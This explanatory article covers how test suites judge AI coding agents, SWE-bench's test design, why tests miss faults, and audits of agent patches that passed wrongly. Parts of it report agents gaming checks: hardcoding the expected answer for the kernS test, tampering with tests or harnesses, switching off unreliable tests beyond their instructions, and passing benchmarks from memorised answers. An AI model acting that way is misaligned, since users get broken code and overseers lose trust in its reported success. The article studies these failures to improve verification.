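# Test suites that pass while missing the behaviour that matters, and AI agents that work until they pass

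## How an agent loop uses a test suite as its judge

A test suite is a collection of short programs that run parts of a larger program and compare the results with expected ones. Programmers have long used test suites to catch their own mistakes, and in 2025 and 2026 many also used them to judge the work of AI coding agents. A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. The agent writes code, runs the suite, revises whatever made a test fail, and stops once every test passes, without anyone having to look at the steps in between.

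This saves people a lot of time, but it makes the result depend heavily on the tests. A suite almost never checks everything a person wants from a program, so an agent can stop with every test passing while the program is still wrong.

### The parts of the loop

The *specification* is everything the person wants the program to do, written down or not. Someone who asks for a customer list in alphabetical order also expects every customer to stay on it, even if they don't say so. The *verifier* is whatever returns a verdict on the work, here usually a test suite. The *verifier coverage gap* is the required behaviour that the verifier leaves unchecked. A *stopping rule* determines when the agent may finish. A *closed agent loop* is a cycle of attempts in which the stopping rule depends on an automatic verdict and no person judges the work in between.

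*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, sends it the user's request as text. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. The harness carries out any tool request, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces its final message and the turn ends. Test failures reach the model as text, like any other tool output.

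By default, the model itself decides when it has finished, and a person then checks the result. *Loop engineering*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the agent Claude Code, describes how to give that decision to a second, smaller model. The user types `/goal` followed by a condition. After each turn the second model judges whether the condition holds, and if it does not, the agent goes back to work. According to Anthropic's documentation of the command, this evaluator only reads the conversation and runs nothing itself. The advice is therefore to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", perhaps with a limit of 20 turns. With a condition like this, the evaluator relies on the test output in the conversation to judge whether the work is finished.

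### One test and one turn

A real example shows how little a single test may cover. A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that a function named `kernS`, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The developers' fix came with a new test, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

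This is nearly the smallest possible unit test. It has an input (the text in quotation marks), a call (to `kernS`) and an expected result (the expression after the double equals sign). The test passes if the two sides match and fails if they differ or the function crashes.

Suppose a developer adds this line to the project and asks an agent to fix the failing test. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the usual steps. The agent runs the suite and sees from the error that a variable named `kern` has no value yet. It searches for the file that defines the function, reads it, edits it and runs the suite again. If the first edit stops the crash but produces the wrong expression, the test fails with a different message, and the agent reads that and edits again. Once every test passes, it stops and reports the bug fixed. That may well be true, but the new evidence covers only one piece of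 text that a user might type.

### The two groups of tests in SWE-bench

Much of the research on coding agents relies on SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests this kind of repair with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request (a proposed change that the project's maintainers reviewed and merged) that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the change, and has to write its own fix.

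Two groups of tests then grade that fix. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the human-written change, so they check whether the agent has solved the reported problem. The *pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the human-written change, so they check whether the agent has broken anything that used to work. A fix counts only if both groups pass. The agent sees neither group, so these are *held-out tests*. In most everyday loops, the agent can read and run the suite as it works, so the tests are *visible tests*.

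The human-written change (the *reference solution*, or "gold patch") determines which tests fall into which group. This is a practical way to build thousands of tasks, but the developers who made the change wrote those tests to confirm their own fix, without considering how someone else's might go wrong. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the benchmark's best-known edition runs only the tests in files that the human change touched, so a fix that breaks something elsewhere in the project can still count as a success.

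OpenAI, which sponsored that edition, SWE-bench Verified, no longer recommends it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit found many faulty tasks there too. SWE-Bench Pro keeps the same two-part requirement that new tests pass and existing functions still work.

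### Four possible verdicts

Work can be right or wrong, and the suite can accept or refuse it.

| | All tests pass: work accepted | A test fails: work refused |
|---|---|---|
| Work meets the specification | Correct acceptance | *False rejection* |
| Work does not meet the specification | *False pass* | Correct refusal |

The plain names avoid confusion. AI researchers tend to call a false pass a "false positive", as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) does, a paper by the team behind the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba. Software testers call it a "false negative", which their profession's standard glossary, as reproduced on imbus' *false negative result* page, defines as a test result that fails to reveal a defect that is there.

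OpenAI gives an example of a false rejection from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had complained that a function ignored one of its settings. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the test passed only if the function warned users that the setting was obsolete. The warning also had to match the exact wording that the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. The user's complaint did not include anything about a warning, and OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible.

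A false rejection occurs when the tests require something outside the specification, and a false pass occurs when they omit something the specification requires and the work gets it wrong. One suite can have both faults. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found overly strict tests as well as tests that let incomplete fixes through. After a false rejection, the agent keeps trying, at growing expense, until someone investigates, whereas a false pass ends the loop and looks like success from the outside.

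People who vet tests have not always looked for tests that accept wrong solutions as carefully as for tests that reject valid ones. When OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen SWE-bench tasks for the Verified edition, it worried mainly that the benchmark underrated its models. The screeners therefore graded each task on whether its tests would reject valid solutions, and they could mention easily gamed tests in a free comment field. The one-line `kernS` test received the best possible grade, with the remark that it would cover all possible solutions. It does accept every correct solution, but it would also accept some wrong ones.

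### Mistakes, code shaped to the tests, and interference

The `kernS` case helps to separate some things that discussions of "cheating" agents often run together.

An agent may make an honest mistake that the tests miss, as a tired human could. It may set a variable on the path that "(2*x)/(x-1)" takes through the function but overlook another path on which the variable is still empty. The suite passes because no test follows that other path.

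The agent may instead shape its code to the tests. The crudest way is to leave the bug in place and add a line that returns the expected answer when the input is exactly "(2*x)/(x-1)". This patch would pass both groups of SWE-bench tests, because the program would behave as before on every other input. The agent could write it without seeing the test, since the same text appears in the user's complaint. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task, whether or not the agent does so deliberately.

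An agent can also interfere with the tests themselves by deleting them, loosening them or altering the program that runs them. Anthropic's course material for developers recommends a fairly direct remedy, which is a rule in the harness that blocks all edits to test files during a repair. The rule doesn't prevent honest mistakes or code written to fit the tests, since neither involves editing the test files. The same material says that a passing test which existed before the fix, and which the agent could not rewrite, "is proof the bug is gone", but such a test proves only that the code now handles the case it checks.

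The Qwen Team ran an automated review of one of its models at work on training tasks. The review flagged overfitting to visible tests in 30% of attempts, tampering with the tests' expected answers in about 4%, and tampering with the surrounding test machinery in about 8%. The 30% counts attempts that showed a suspicious way of working, whether or not they passed, so it doesn't measure how often the model passed falsely. Those attempts passed less often than average (52% against 60%). Still, the review suggests that fitting code to the tests is much more common than tampering.

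It can be hard to tell from the finished code alone whether an agent made an honest mistake or shaped the code to the tests. It may have written too narrow a condition because it misread the request, or because it stopped working on the problem once the error message went away. The Qwen Team checks the record of the agent's commands and edits to tell which happened, though the difference matters less to people who use the program.

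### Loops in current use

The best-known loop of this kind is a one-line shell command that endlessly feeds the same written prompt to a coding agent. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley published the technique in July 2025, according to HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph*, and named it after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* breaks each round into steps: the agent picks an unfinished task from a list, writes the code, runs the tests and other checks, and commits the change if they pass. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley calls the tests and other checks "back pressure", meaning anything that rejects bad code. He also found that models tended to write placeholders instead of full implementations, which he blamed on training that rewards code for compiling. His prompt forbids placeholders, in capital letters, but he warns that the agent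 may ignore this at first.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a larger version of this loop. Carlini, at Anthropic, ran 16 agents in endless loops on a shared codebase without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel.

Another design keeps the best result so far instead of stopping at the first pass. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released an example, autoresearch, in March 2026. The agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures the result. It keeps the change if the score improved and reverts it otherwise, repeating this about 100 times a night (turab45, *karpathy/autoresearch*). Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% performance gain after 37 overnight experiments, according to Fortune (2026). Developers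 have also used the method to make ordinary software faster. The software company Software Mansion lists a robust test suite among the conditions for success, because the tests let the agent discard changes that break correctness. The speed score rewards any shortcut, so the agent can sacrifice any behaviour the tests don't check.

Companies also run agents in the background, with no engineer watching. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* series describes a system that makes the same kind of change across thousands of software components. The agent can call a verification tool but isn't shown how it works. The tool chooses checks to suit the component, runs the formatting, build and tests, and returns a short message. The relevant checks all run again before the agent can open a pull request, and every one must pass. Spotify then added a language model as a further judge, which compares the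 change with the original prompt. It vetoes about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects itself in half of those. The most common reason for a veto is that the agent went beyond its instructions, for example by switching off unreliable tests. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge's decisions.

### Why the suite becomes the main oversight

Spotify ranks its agent's failures by severity. Producing nothing is a minor annoyance, and when a change fails the automatic checks, an engineer loses some time. The most serious failure is a change that passes the checks but does the wrong thing. The company says reviewers have trouble spotting such changes in a batch that touches thousands of components, and that these changes can break the live product once merged.

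These systems keep human review but are designed to need less of it. Anthropic argues in its course material that if nothing checks an agent's code early, a person has to check all of it and becomes the bottleneck. The agent should instead iterate until the checks pass before an engineer sees the work, so that the engineer can concentrate on intent and risk when approving the change. Anthropic also proposes measuring success by review time per change, which should fall as the tests catch what reviewers used to catch. This is sensible for behaviour the tests cover, but it leaves the engineer less time to find the faults they miss. The Qwen Team describes the same problem in training, where expert human review is trustworthy but cannot scale, while unit tests scale well but cover "only a thin layer of intent".

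The humans write better tests instead. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because he thought the verifier had to be "nearly perfect" or the agent would solve the wrong problem. He watched for mistakes and designed new tests as he found them. When the agents began to break old features almost every time they added a new one, he built stricter automatic checks. With autonomous systems, he writes, "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done", when it rarely is. He used to find security holes in other companies' products for a living, and the experiment left him uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

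## How a test can run the code and still miss the fault

As the `kernS` test showed, a pass proves only that the program gave an accepted answer to one input, under the conditions in which the test ran. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter from a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as checking a program on a finite set of cases chosen from a usually infinite range. A complex system can also react differently to the same input depending on its state, so the input alone may not fully define a test. For example, a function that calculates delivery dates may pass every test until 29 February.

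A test suite can try only a sample of a program's possible inputs. *Model-driven Test Design* (Johnson-Matthews, 2024) gives the example of a function that averages three whole numbers. Each number can take over 4 billion values, so there are about 80 octillion possible tests (an 8 followed by 28 zeros). A computer running a billion tests every second would need around 2.5 trillion years to finish. Even when the sample runs a faulty line of code, it often doesn't reveal the fault.

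### Four conditions for exposing a fault

Testers distinguish three things that most people would call a bug. Johnson's *Chapter 1 & 2 Highlights*, adapted from slides by the textbook authors Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt, defines a *fault* as a defect in the code, an *error* as the incorrect internal state that a fault produces when the program runs, and a *failure* as incorrect behaviour visible from outside.

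A test exposes a fault only if four things happen in order. The test has to run the faulty code (*reach*). Running that code has to cause an error in the program's state, the values it holds in memory (*infect*). The error has to affect the program's output or final state (*propagate*). The test has to check the part of the output or final state that is wrong (*reveal*). If any of these doesn't happen, the test passes despite the fault.

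*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) illustrates this with a subscription account that starts with a balance of 10. A function charges 10 for the month, marks the customer as an active member, and then cancels the membership if the balance is below zero. The planted fault changes "below zero" to "zero or below". The test charges one month, which runs the altered line. The balance is now 0, so the program cancels the membership the customer has just paid for, and the status is still wrong when the test ends. The test passes because it checks only that the charge succeeded and that the balance is 0, both of which are true.

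In that example only the last condition is missing. If the account had started with 20, the test would have reached the fault without infecting the program's state, because neither version of the check cancels a membership with 10 left in the account. And if a later step had restored the correct status from a payment record, the error would have disappeared before any test could detect it.

The first three conditions come from research by Larry Morell, Offutt and others, and Offutt and Nan Li later added the fourth. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, turned the first three into probabilities that a tester can estimate by running the program, in order to predict whether testing would uncover a fault at a given place in the code. With the fourth added, the chance that a random test exposes a particular fault is

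P(reach) × P(infect, if reached) × P(propagate, if infected) × P(reveal, if propagated).

Suppose half of all tests run a faulty line, one in ten of those runs corrupts the program's state, the corruption lasts until the end of the test in 80% of those cases, and the assertions check the corrupted value in half of those. Multiplying these gives 0.02, so only one test in 50 would fail, even though half of them run the faulty line.

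Du and colleagues measured these steps by making more than 40,000 *mutants* (copies of a program with a small deliberate change) from ten open-source projects and following them through 1.1 million test runs. Once a test ran the changed code, the program's state usually went wrong (64.3% to 94.1% of the time), and the error then usually lasted to the end of the test (84.9% to 92.6%). Even then, the tests often failed to reveal it. Between 18.5% and 89.4% of the mutants that survived every test had left some trace in the program's state that a stricter assertion could potentially have caught, though some of those traces may have been harmless.

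Mutants probably overstate how often the faults that agents leave behind would infect the program's state. Many of the mutants crashed almost at once, which fails a test before it reaches its assertions. An agent that runs the suite as it works will already have removed such faults. Those left in its finished code are more likely to be ones that do no harm on any of the suite's inputs.

### The database password in Django

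A fault of exactly this kind turned up in Django, a widely used framework for building websites in Python. One of Django's commands opens a session with the site's PostgreSQL database by starting a separate program, `psql`, which needs the database password. Django used to write the password to a temporary file. Bowring, in *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, suggested passing it in an environment variable instead (a named value that a program receives when it starts), using the Python function `subprocess.run`. The developers accepted the idea, and the change later became a SWE-bench task, django-10973. The important lines of Django's *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client* are these:

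```python
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

The call `str(passwd)` converts the password to a string, meaning a piece of text. According to Python's *subprocess* documentation, the environment variables passed to a new program must be strings, or raw bytes on some systems. But if someone types the password 123456 into a Python settings file without quotation marks, Python reads it as a number.

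Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, who used language models to write stricter tests for SWE-bench tasks, found 25 patches by coding agents that leave this conversion out. One of them came from the agent that then ranked first on SWE-bench Verified:

```python
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

All 25 pass the original tests. Without the connection details that don't matter here, Django's basic test looks like this:

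```python
self.assertEqual(
    self._run_it({..., 'password': 'somepassword'}),
    ([...], 'somepassword'),
)
```

The helper `_run_it` calls Django's function and returns the command line meant for `psql` and the value of `PGPASSWORD`. It temporarily replaces `subprocess.run` with a mock, a stand-in that records what it receives and reports success, so `psql` never starts.

Two of the five tests in the Django test file never reach the fault. One supplies no password and the other supplies no connection details at all, so the program skips the faulty line. The remaining three reach it, with the passwords "somepassword", "some:password" and "sésame". These are already strings, so converting them to strings changes nothing. The program's state is the same as it would be with the correct fix, so there is no infection, and no assertion could have caught the fault on those inputs.

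Yu and colleagues exposed the 25 patches with a test that supplies a whole number as the password. In the style of Django's own tests, such a test would be:

```python
self.assertEqual(
    self._run_it({..., 'password': 123456}),
    ([...], '123456'),
)
```

The faulty line runs, and the environment holds the number 123456 instead of the text "123456". The stand-in records the number and `_run_it` returns it, so the error has propagated. The test fails because the assertion compares the number with the text, and Python treats them as different.

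The test needs to check the password because the stand-in for `subprocess.run` accepts anything. The real function would stop with an error if it received a number, so almost any test that called it would fail. If the new test checked only the command line for `psql`, it would pass, even though a user with the same password would get an error instead of a database session.

Whether the 25 patches are wrong is debatable. Bowring's request doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. Django's older code would also have crashed on a numeric password, because it performed a text-only operation on it, though the same function did convert the port number to text. So an agent could do everything the request asked, break nothing that used to work, and still write one of these patches. Yu and colleagues take the requirement from the developers' own fix and from Python's rule about environment variables.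 That seems reasonable, since somebody with a numeric password will get the error regardless of what the request said. But nobody had written the requirement down, and the agents couldn't see the developers' fix.

### The test oracle problem

The *test oracle* is the part of a test that checks whether an observed result is right. In the Django test, it is the comparison with "somepassword". Whoever writes the comparison has to know the right answer first. Often nobody knows it, or finding it takes a lot of work, and this is called the *test oracle problem*.

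Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the possible mistakes precisely. They write D for an actual oracle and G for the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. If *a* is a record of what a tester did to the program and what the tester then observed, an oracle is

- sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), so that it accepts only correct behaviour;
- complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), so that it accepts all correct behaviour.

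An unsound oracle leads to false passes, and an incomplete one leads to false rejections. False passes can also occur when the suite lacks an input that would expose the fault. The subscription test has an unsound oracle because it accepts wrong behaviour that occurs during the test. Django's basic test is right to accept how the program handles "somepassword", but the faulty patches pass the suite because no test checks any other kind of password. A better assertion would fix the subscription test, whereas Django's suite needs another kind of password as input and someone who knows how the program should handle it.

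Finding the input is easier than checking the result. When Barr and colleagues wrote their survey, researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades. They had made many advances, but none settled how to check the results. A tool that fed random values to Django would soon try a number as the password. To check the result, it would need a rule for whether the program should convert the number, refuse it with a clear message or simply crash.

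Barr and colleagues group the possible sources of an answer, and the Django case shows how these sources can give different answers. A formal specification would give the correct one, but Django had none for this function, and most testers in industry don't have one either. An oracle can also come from other material, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Here the earlier version crashed on numbers, so a comparison with it would have treated a crash as normal. An *implicit* oracle relies on knowledge that applies to nearly every program, such as the fact that crashes are bad. It would have caught the fault, but only if the test had used the real `subprocess.run` instead of the stand-in.

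When none of these is good enough, the last source is a person who knows the informal expectations, the customs of the field and what the software is for. The survey counted 694 publications on test oracles and related subjects from 1978 to 2012, and only 56 of them dealt with cases where no automatic oracle exists. In a closed agent loop, the person with this knowledge has usually left before the agent starts work, so the agent has to guess whatever they left out of both the tests and the request.

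The human-written solution in a benchmark can stand in for the missing person, but it contains accidental choices as well as requirements. Yu and colleagues describe a task from pytest, a Python testing tool that crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The developers' fix also cut the displayed text to 42 characters, which the reported problem did not call for. One of the new machine-written tests required at most 42 characters, so it would have rejected good fixes. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks, found tests of this sort in 53, and revised or removed them before reporting their main results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of such evaluations, recommends judging stricter tests by how many valid solutions they still accept as well as by how many invalid ones they catch. The Django test could reject valid solutions, because it would also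 fail code that refuses numeric passwords with a helpful message, which a developer might reasonably choose.

### What test suites leave out

Suppose an agent writes code that lets an online shop's customers pay with gift vouchers, and every test passes. The table gives an example of each kind of omission the suite may have, along with the condition that is usually missing.

| What the suite leaves out | Example | Missing condition |
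|---|---|---|
| Unreached code | Separate code handles vouchers in foreign currencies, and no test uses one | Reach |
| Inputs never tried | All test vouchers are for whole pounds, and one for £19.99 comes out a penny short | Infect |
| Weak assertions | A test checks that the customer gets a receipt, but not the amount on it | Reveal |
| Combinations of features | Vouchers work and sale discounts work, but together they push the price below zero | Infect |
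| Invalid input that the program should refuse | The shop accepts a voucher that expired last year | Infect |
| Side effects | The price is right, but the voucher stays valid and the customer can spend it again | Reveal |
| Speed and security | Payment takes a minute, and voucher codes run in sequence, so anyone can guess the next one | Reveal |

Code that no test runs is the easiest of these to find, because ordinary tools can list it. Those tools don't flag the line with the Django fault, because three tests run it.

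Inputs that nobody tried are often small and odd. In a task from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, an agent had to fix code that turns Python expressions back into text. Its version worked on ordinary expressions such as `A[1, 2]`, but it turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which isn't valid Python. The original tests had no example with empty parentheses.

Conditions combine in too many ways for anyone to test them all. A program with 20 on/off settings has over a million possible configurations. Yu and colleagues describe a case from Django's administration pages, where a "Save as new" button makes a copy of a record. The button should appear for users who have permission to add records, but an agent made it appear only for those who could also change existing ones. Most administrators presumably have both permissions, and the tests did not include a user who could add and view records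 but not change them.

Invalid input is easy to forget because people tend to write tests for what a program should do. The fault may also be missing code. If the agent never wrote a check for expired vouchers, no line is faulty, and a coverage tool can report that the tests ran every line. Such gaps can remain after a great deal of testing. For example, the C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote accepts some invalid programs.

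A test can check side effects and qualities such as speed as well as returned values. Barr and colleagues count the contents of a database, the time a program takes and even the power it uses among the things a test can observe. Most unit tests only compare a returned value with an expected one, which is easy and clear but leaves everything else the program did unchecked. In the subscription example, such a test would pass because the returned value was correct, even though the customer's membership was gone.

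A test can catch some faults only if it meets several conditions at once. The payment page may be fast with the ten vouchers in a test database and slow with the million in the real one. A test would miss this slowdown unless it had both a larger database and a time limit.

### What 300 passes can show

Unlike a list of possible gaps, random testing can show how often the program will fail, provided that the tester draws the inputs from real use.

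Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives in practice. If the tester draws *n* of those inputs independently, the chance that every test passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if 300 random tests all pass, either the failure rate is below 1% or an event with less than a 1 in 20 chance has occurred.

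The limit for *n* tests is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05, which is exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, this is about 3/*n* once *n* reaches 30 or so. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If *n* random tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, meaning that a tester who always uses the rule will set the limit too low at most one time in 20.

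The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so a random sample of 300 is as informative for a function with 80 octillion inputs as for one with 80,000. But a program that handles a million requests a day could satisfy the 1% limit and still fail nearly 10,000 times a day. Showing that it fails less than once in a million requests would take about 3 million passing tests. The rule also counts all failures equally, whether the program misplaces a heading or loses a payment.

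The estimate also assumes a good oracle, one that catches every failure. If the assertions catch only half of the failures, 300 passes bound the true failure rate at about 2% instead of 1%. If they catch no failures of some kind, such as vouchers that stay valid after use, no number of passes can bound how often that kind occurs.

Ordinary test suites don't meet the conditions of the rule, because programmers choose the tests by hand. Suppose 2% of Django sites had a number as their database password. A random sample of 300 sites would contain about six of them, and the chance that it contained none would be only 0.2%. A programmer who made up 300 passwords and always put them in quotation marks would be certain to miss the fault, yet 300 passes would look the same whichever way the tests were chosen. Hand-picked tests can still be very good at finding faults, and an experienced tester who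 checks the empty list and the leap year first may find more with 20 tests than a random sample does with 300. But the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, since nobody knows how the chosen cases relate to the ones that users will produce. For a new program, there may also be no record of real use to sample from.

Tuning the code to the tests invalidates the rule, even when the tests are a perfect random sample. The rule is based on the probability that a program with a given failure rate would pass, calculated on the assumption that the program existed before anyone drew the sample. An agent that revises its code until the 300 tests pass will end with 300 passes almost regardless of how well the code works on other inputs. In the extreme case, the code could store all 300 expected answers, as the crude `kernS` patch stores one, and fail on nearly everything else.

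Honest work has the same problem in a milder form. Each time a test fails, the agent repairs the behaviour that the test sampled, so the failure rate on the sample falls faster than the failure rate in use. Each edit can also introduce new faults. To apply the rule to the finished code, someone has to draw 300 new inputs after the last edit. If the code fails on one of them and the agent fixes the fault, that fix is another edit, so someone has to draw another 300.

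## How often work that passes the tests is wrong

To find out how often work that passes a test suite is wrong, someone has to check it by other means. Researchers started doing this before coding agents existed, in studies of automated program repair.

### Program repair before language models

A repair tool takes a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. It makes small changes, such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere in the program, and runs the suite on each altered version until one passes every test. An AI agent that works until the tests pass follows the same loop, with a language model in place of the repair tool's crude search. GenProg is the best-known repair tool, and its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

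Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of GenProg's patches gave correct outputs even on the test suite's own inputs. Some of the tests had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually signals success, and not whether its output was correct. For the other 18 defects, at least one GenProg patch gave correct outputs on those inputs, but only two of these defects had a correct patch. RSRepair had correct patches for two of ten such defects, and AE for three of 27.

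Most of the wrong patches in effect removed functionality. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting a piece of the program or making it stop early. Removing code that causes a test to fail can make the failure go away, and the suite will pass as long as no other test depends on that code. Some patches removed important checks and opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the more elaborate tools. When they repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again on those defects, it produced no patches, correct or incorrect.

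Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the same problem with a second test suite. They collected 998 faulty programs that students submitted for six small assignments in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment's text and one that the researchers generated, mostly automatically, to cover every branch of a model solution. They used GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) to repair the programs with one suite and judged the results with the other.

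The patches often broke behaviour that the first suite had barely tested, and suites with lower coverage led to worse patches. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. The students' own fixes had the same weakness, and neither tool did significantly better than the students. The students never saw the instructor's tests, only how many their program had passed, so some of their failures on the second suite may have been honest mistakes.

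### Rechecking patches that SWE-bench accepted

Coding agents have an advantage over those tools because they can read a description of the problem. Their accepted patches are right much more often, but a noticeable share are still wrong.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, which had passed 311, 301 and 265 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They ran all of each project's tests, not just the test files that the human change touched. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference solution passed, leaving out tests with unstable results and tests of coding style. This caught 26, 23 and 19 patches, an average of 7.8% of those that had passed, and lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points. One of the patches made Django encode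 session data in a way that its existing decoding function couldn't handle. Django already had a test for this, but it was in a file that the benchmark didn't run.

Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to find faults that existing tests miss. It gives a language model both the agent's patch and the reference solution, and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the accepted patches (29.6%). A patch can differ from the reference solution and still be right, so the researchers checked 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because neither the request nor the project made clear what the program should do.

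One of the wrong patches was for SymPy. A user had reported that creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent disabled the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. The user's error went away, but SymPy would now accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. Half of the 22 wrong patches, like this one, solved the reported problem but broke something that used to work.

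In one undecided case, Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, crashed when a user tried to save a figure in a certain way. Both the agent's patch and the reference solution stop the crash, but with the agent's patch, a reloaded figure no longer has its canvas (the object Matplotlib draws it on), and it is unclear from the request whether it should keep one.

The researchers used this sample to estimate an overall rate. If the sample's rate of 22 in 77 holds for all 260 patches, about 74 of them are wrong. Another 23 patches had failed the full test run without PatchDiff flagging them, which brings the total to about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%. On this estimate, the agents' scores were about 6.4 points too high. The researchers counted none of the undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the rate would be about 31%.

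*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covered many more agents but found fewer errors in each. The patches came from the public leaderboards, which had 45 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 44 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller edition with 300 tasks. A language model wrote extra tests. When an agent's patch and the reference solution gave different results on them, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were at fault. The study found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 23 in Lite and 26 in Verified, with some in both. One task asked for a charting function that could handle missing data. The original test had gaps in both the x and the y values, and one agent's patch passed it but stopped with an error if only x had a gap.

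On the under-tested tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 previously accepted patches in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (15.7%). These rates cover only tasks with known gaps in their tests, not the whole benchmark.

UTBoost also found a fault in SWE-bench's grading program, which identifies passed tests from a text log. The program misread entries that ran over two lines, and in one case it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Yu and colleagues' repair changed the lists of required tests for more than half of the tasks and exposed 64 wrongly accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. Some of these had also failed the new tests, so the new tests and the repair together caught 176 patches in Lite and 169 in Verified, 345 in total. The leading agent's score on Verified dropped from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the second-place agent.

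### Tests that refuse correct work

OpenAI audited the tasks rather than the patches. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, and 18.8% had tests that checked for functionality the request didn't mention. One task was to make pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, use type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions, so a solution that gives its helper a different name fails before any test runs.

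The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which is still well above the 5% to 10% error rate mentioned in *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research organisation Epoch AI explains how it runs the benchmark. The audit was also likely to miss false passes, because a model will usually pass a task whose tests are too lax, so OpenAI would have had no reason to select it.

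OpenAI also stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because it concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the request, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had information about the parameter from Django's later history. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference solution or the exact wording of some tasks.

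Its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, has 731 public tasks. The best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

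Overly strict tests were one of the main faults. Some requests also left out things that the tests required, or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. False passes happen when tests check too little of the requested feature. For 9.4% of the benchmark, this fault was the engineers' most common verdict, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews, which suggests that missing tests are harder to spot than unreasonable ones. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, instead of adapting tests from pull requests.

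Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. It may have benefited from lax tests, guessed an unstated detail or remembered the answer, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

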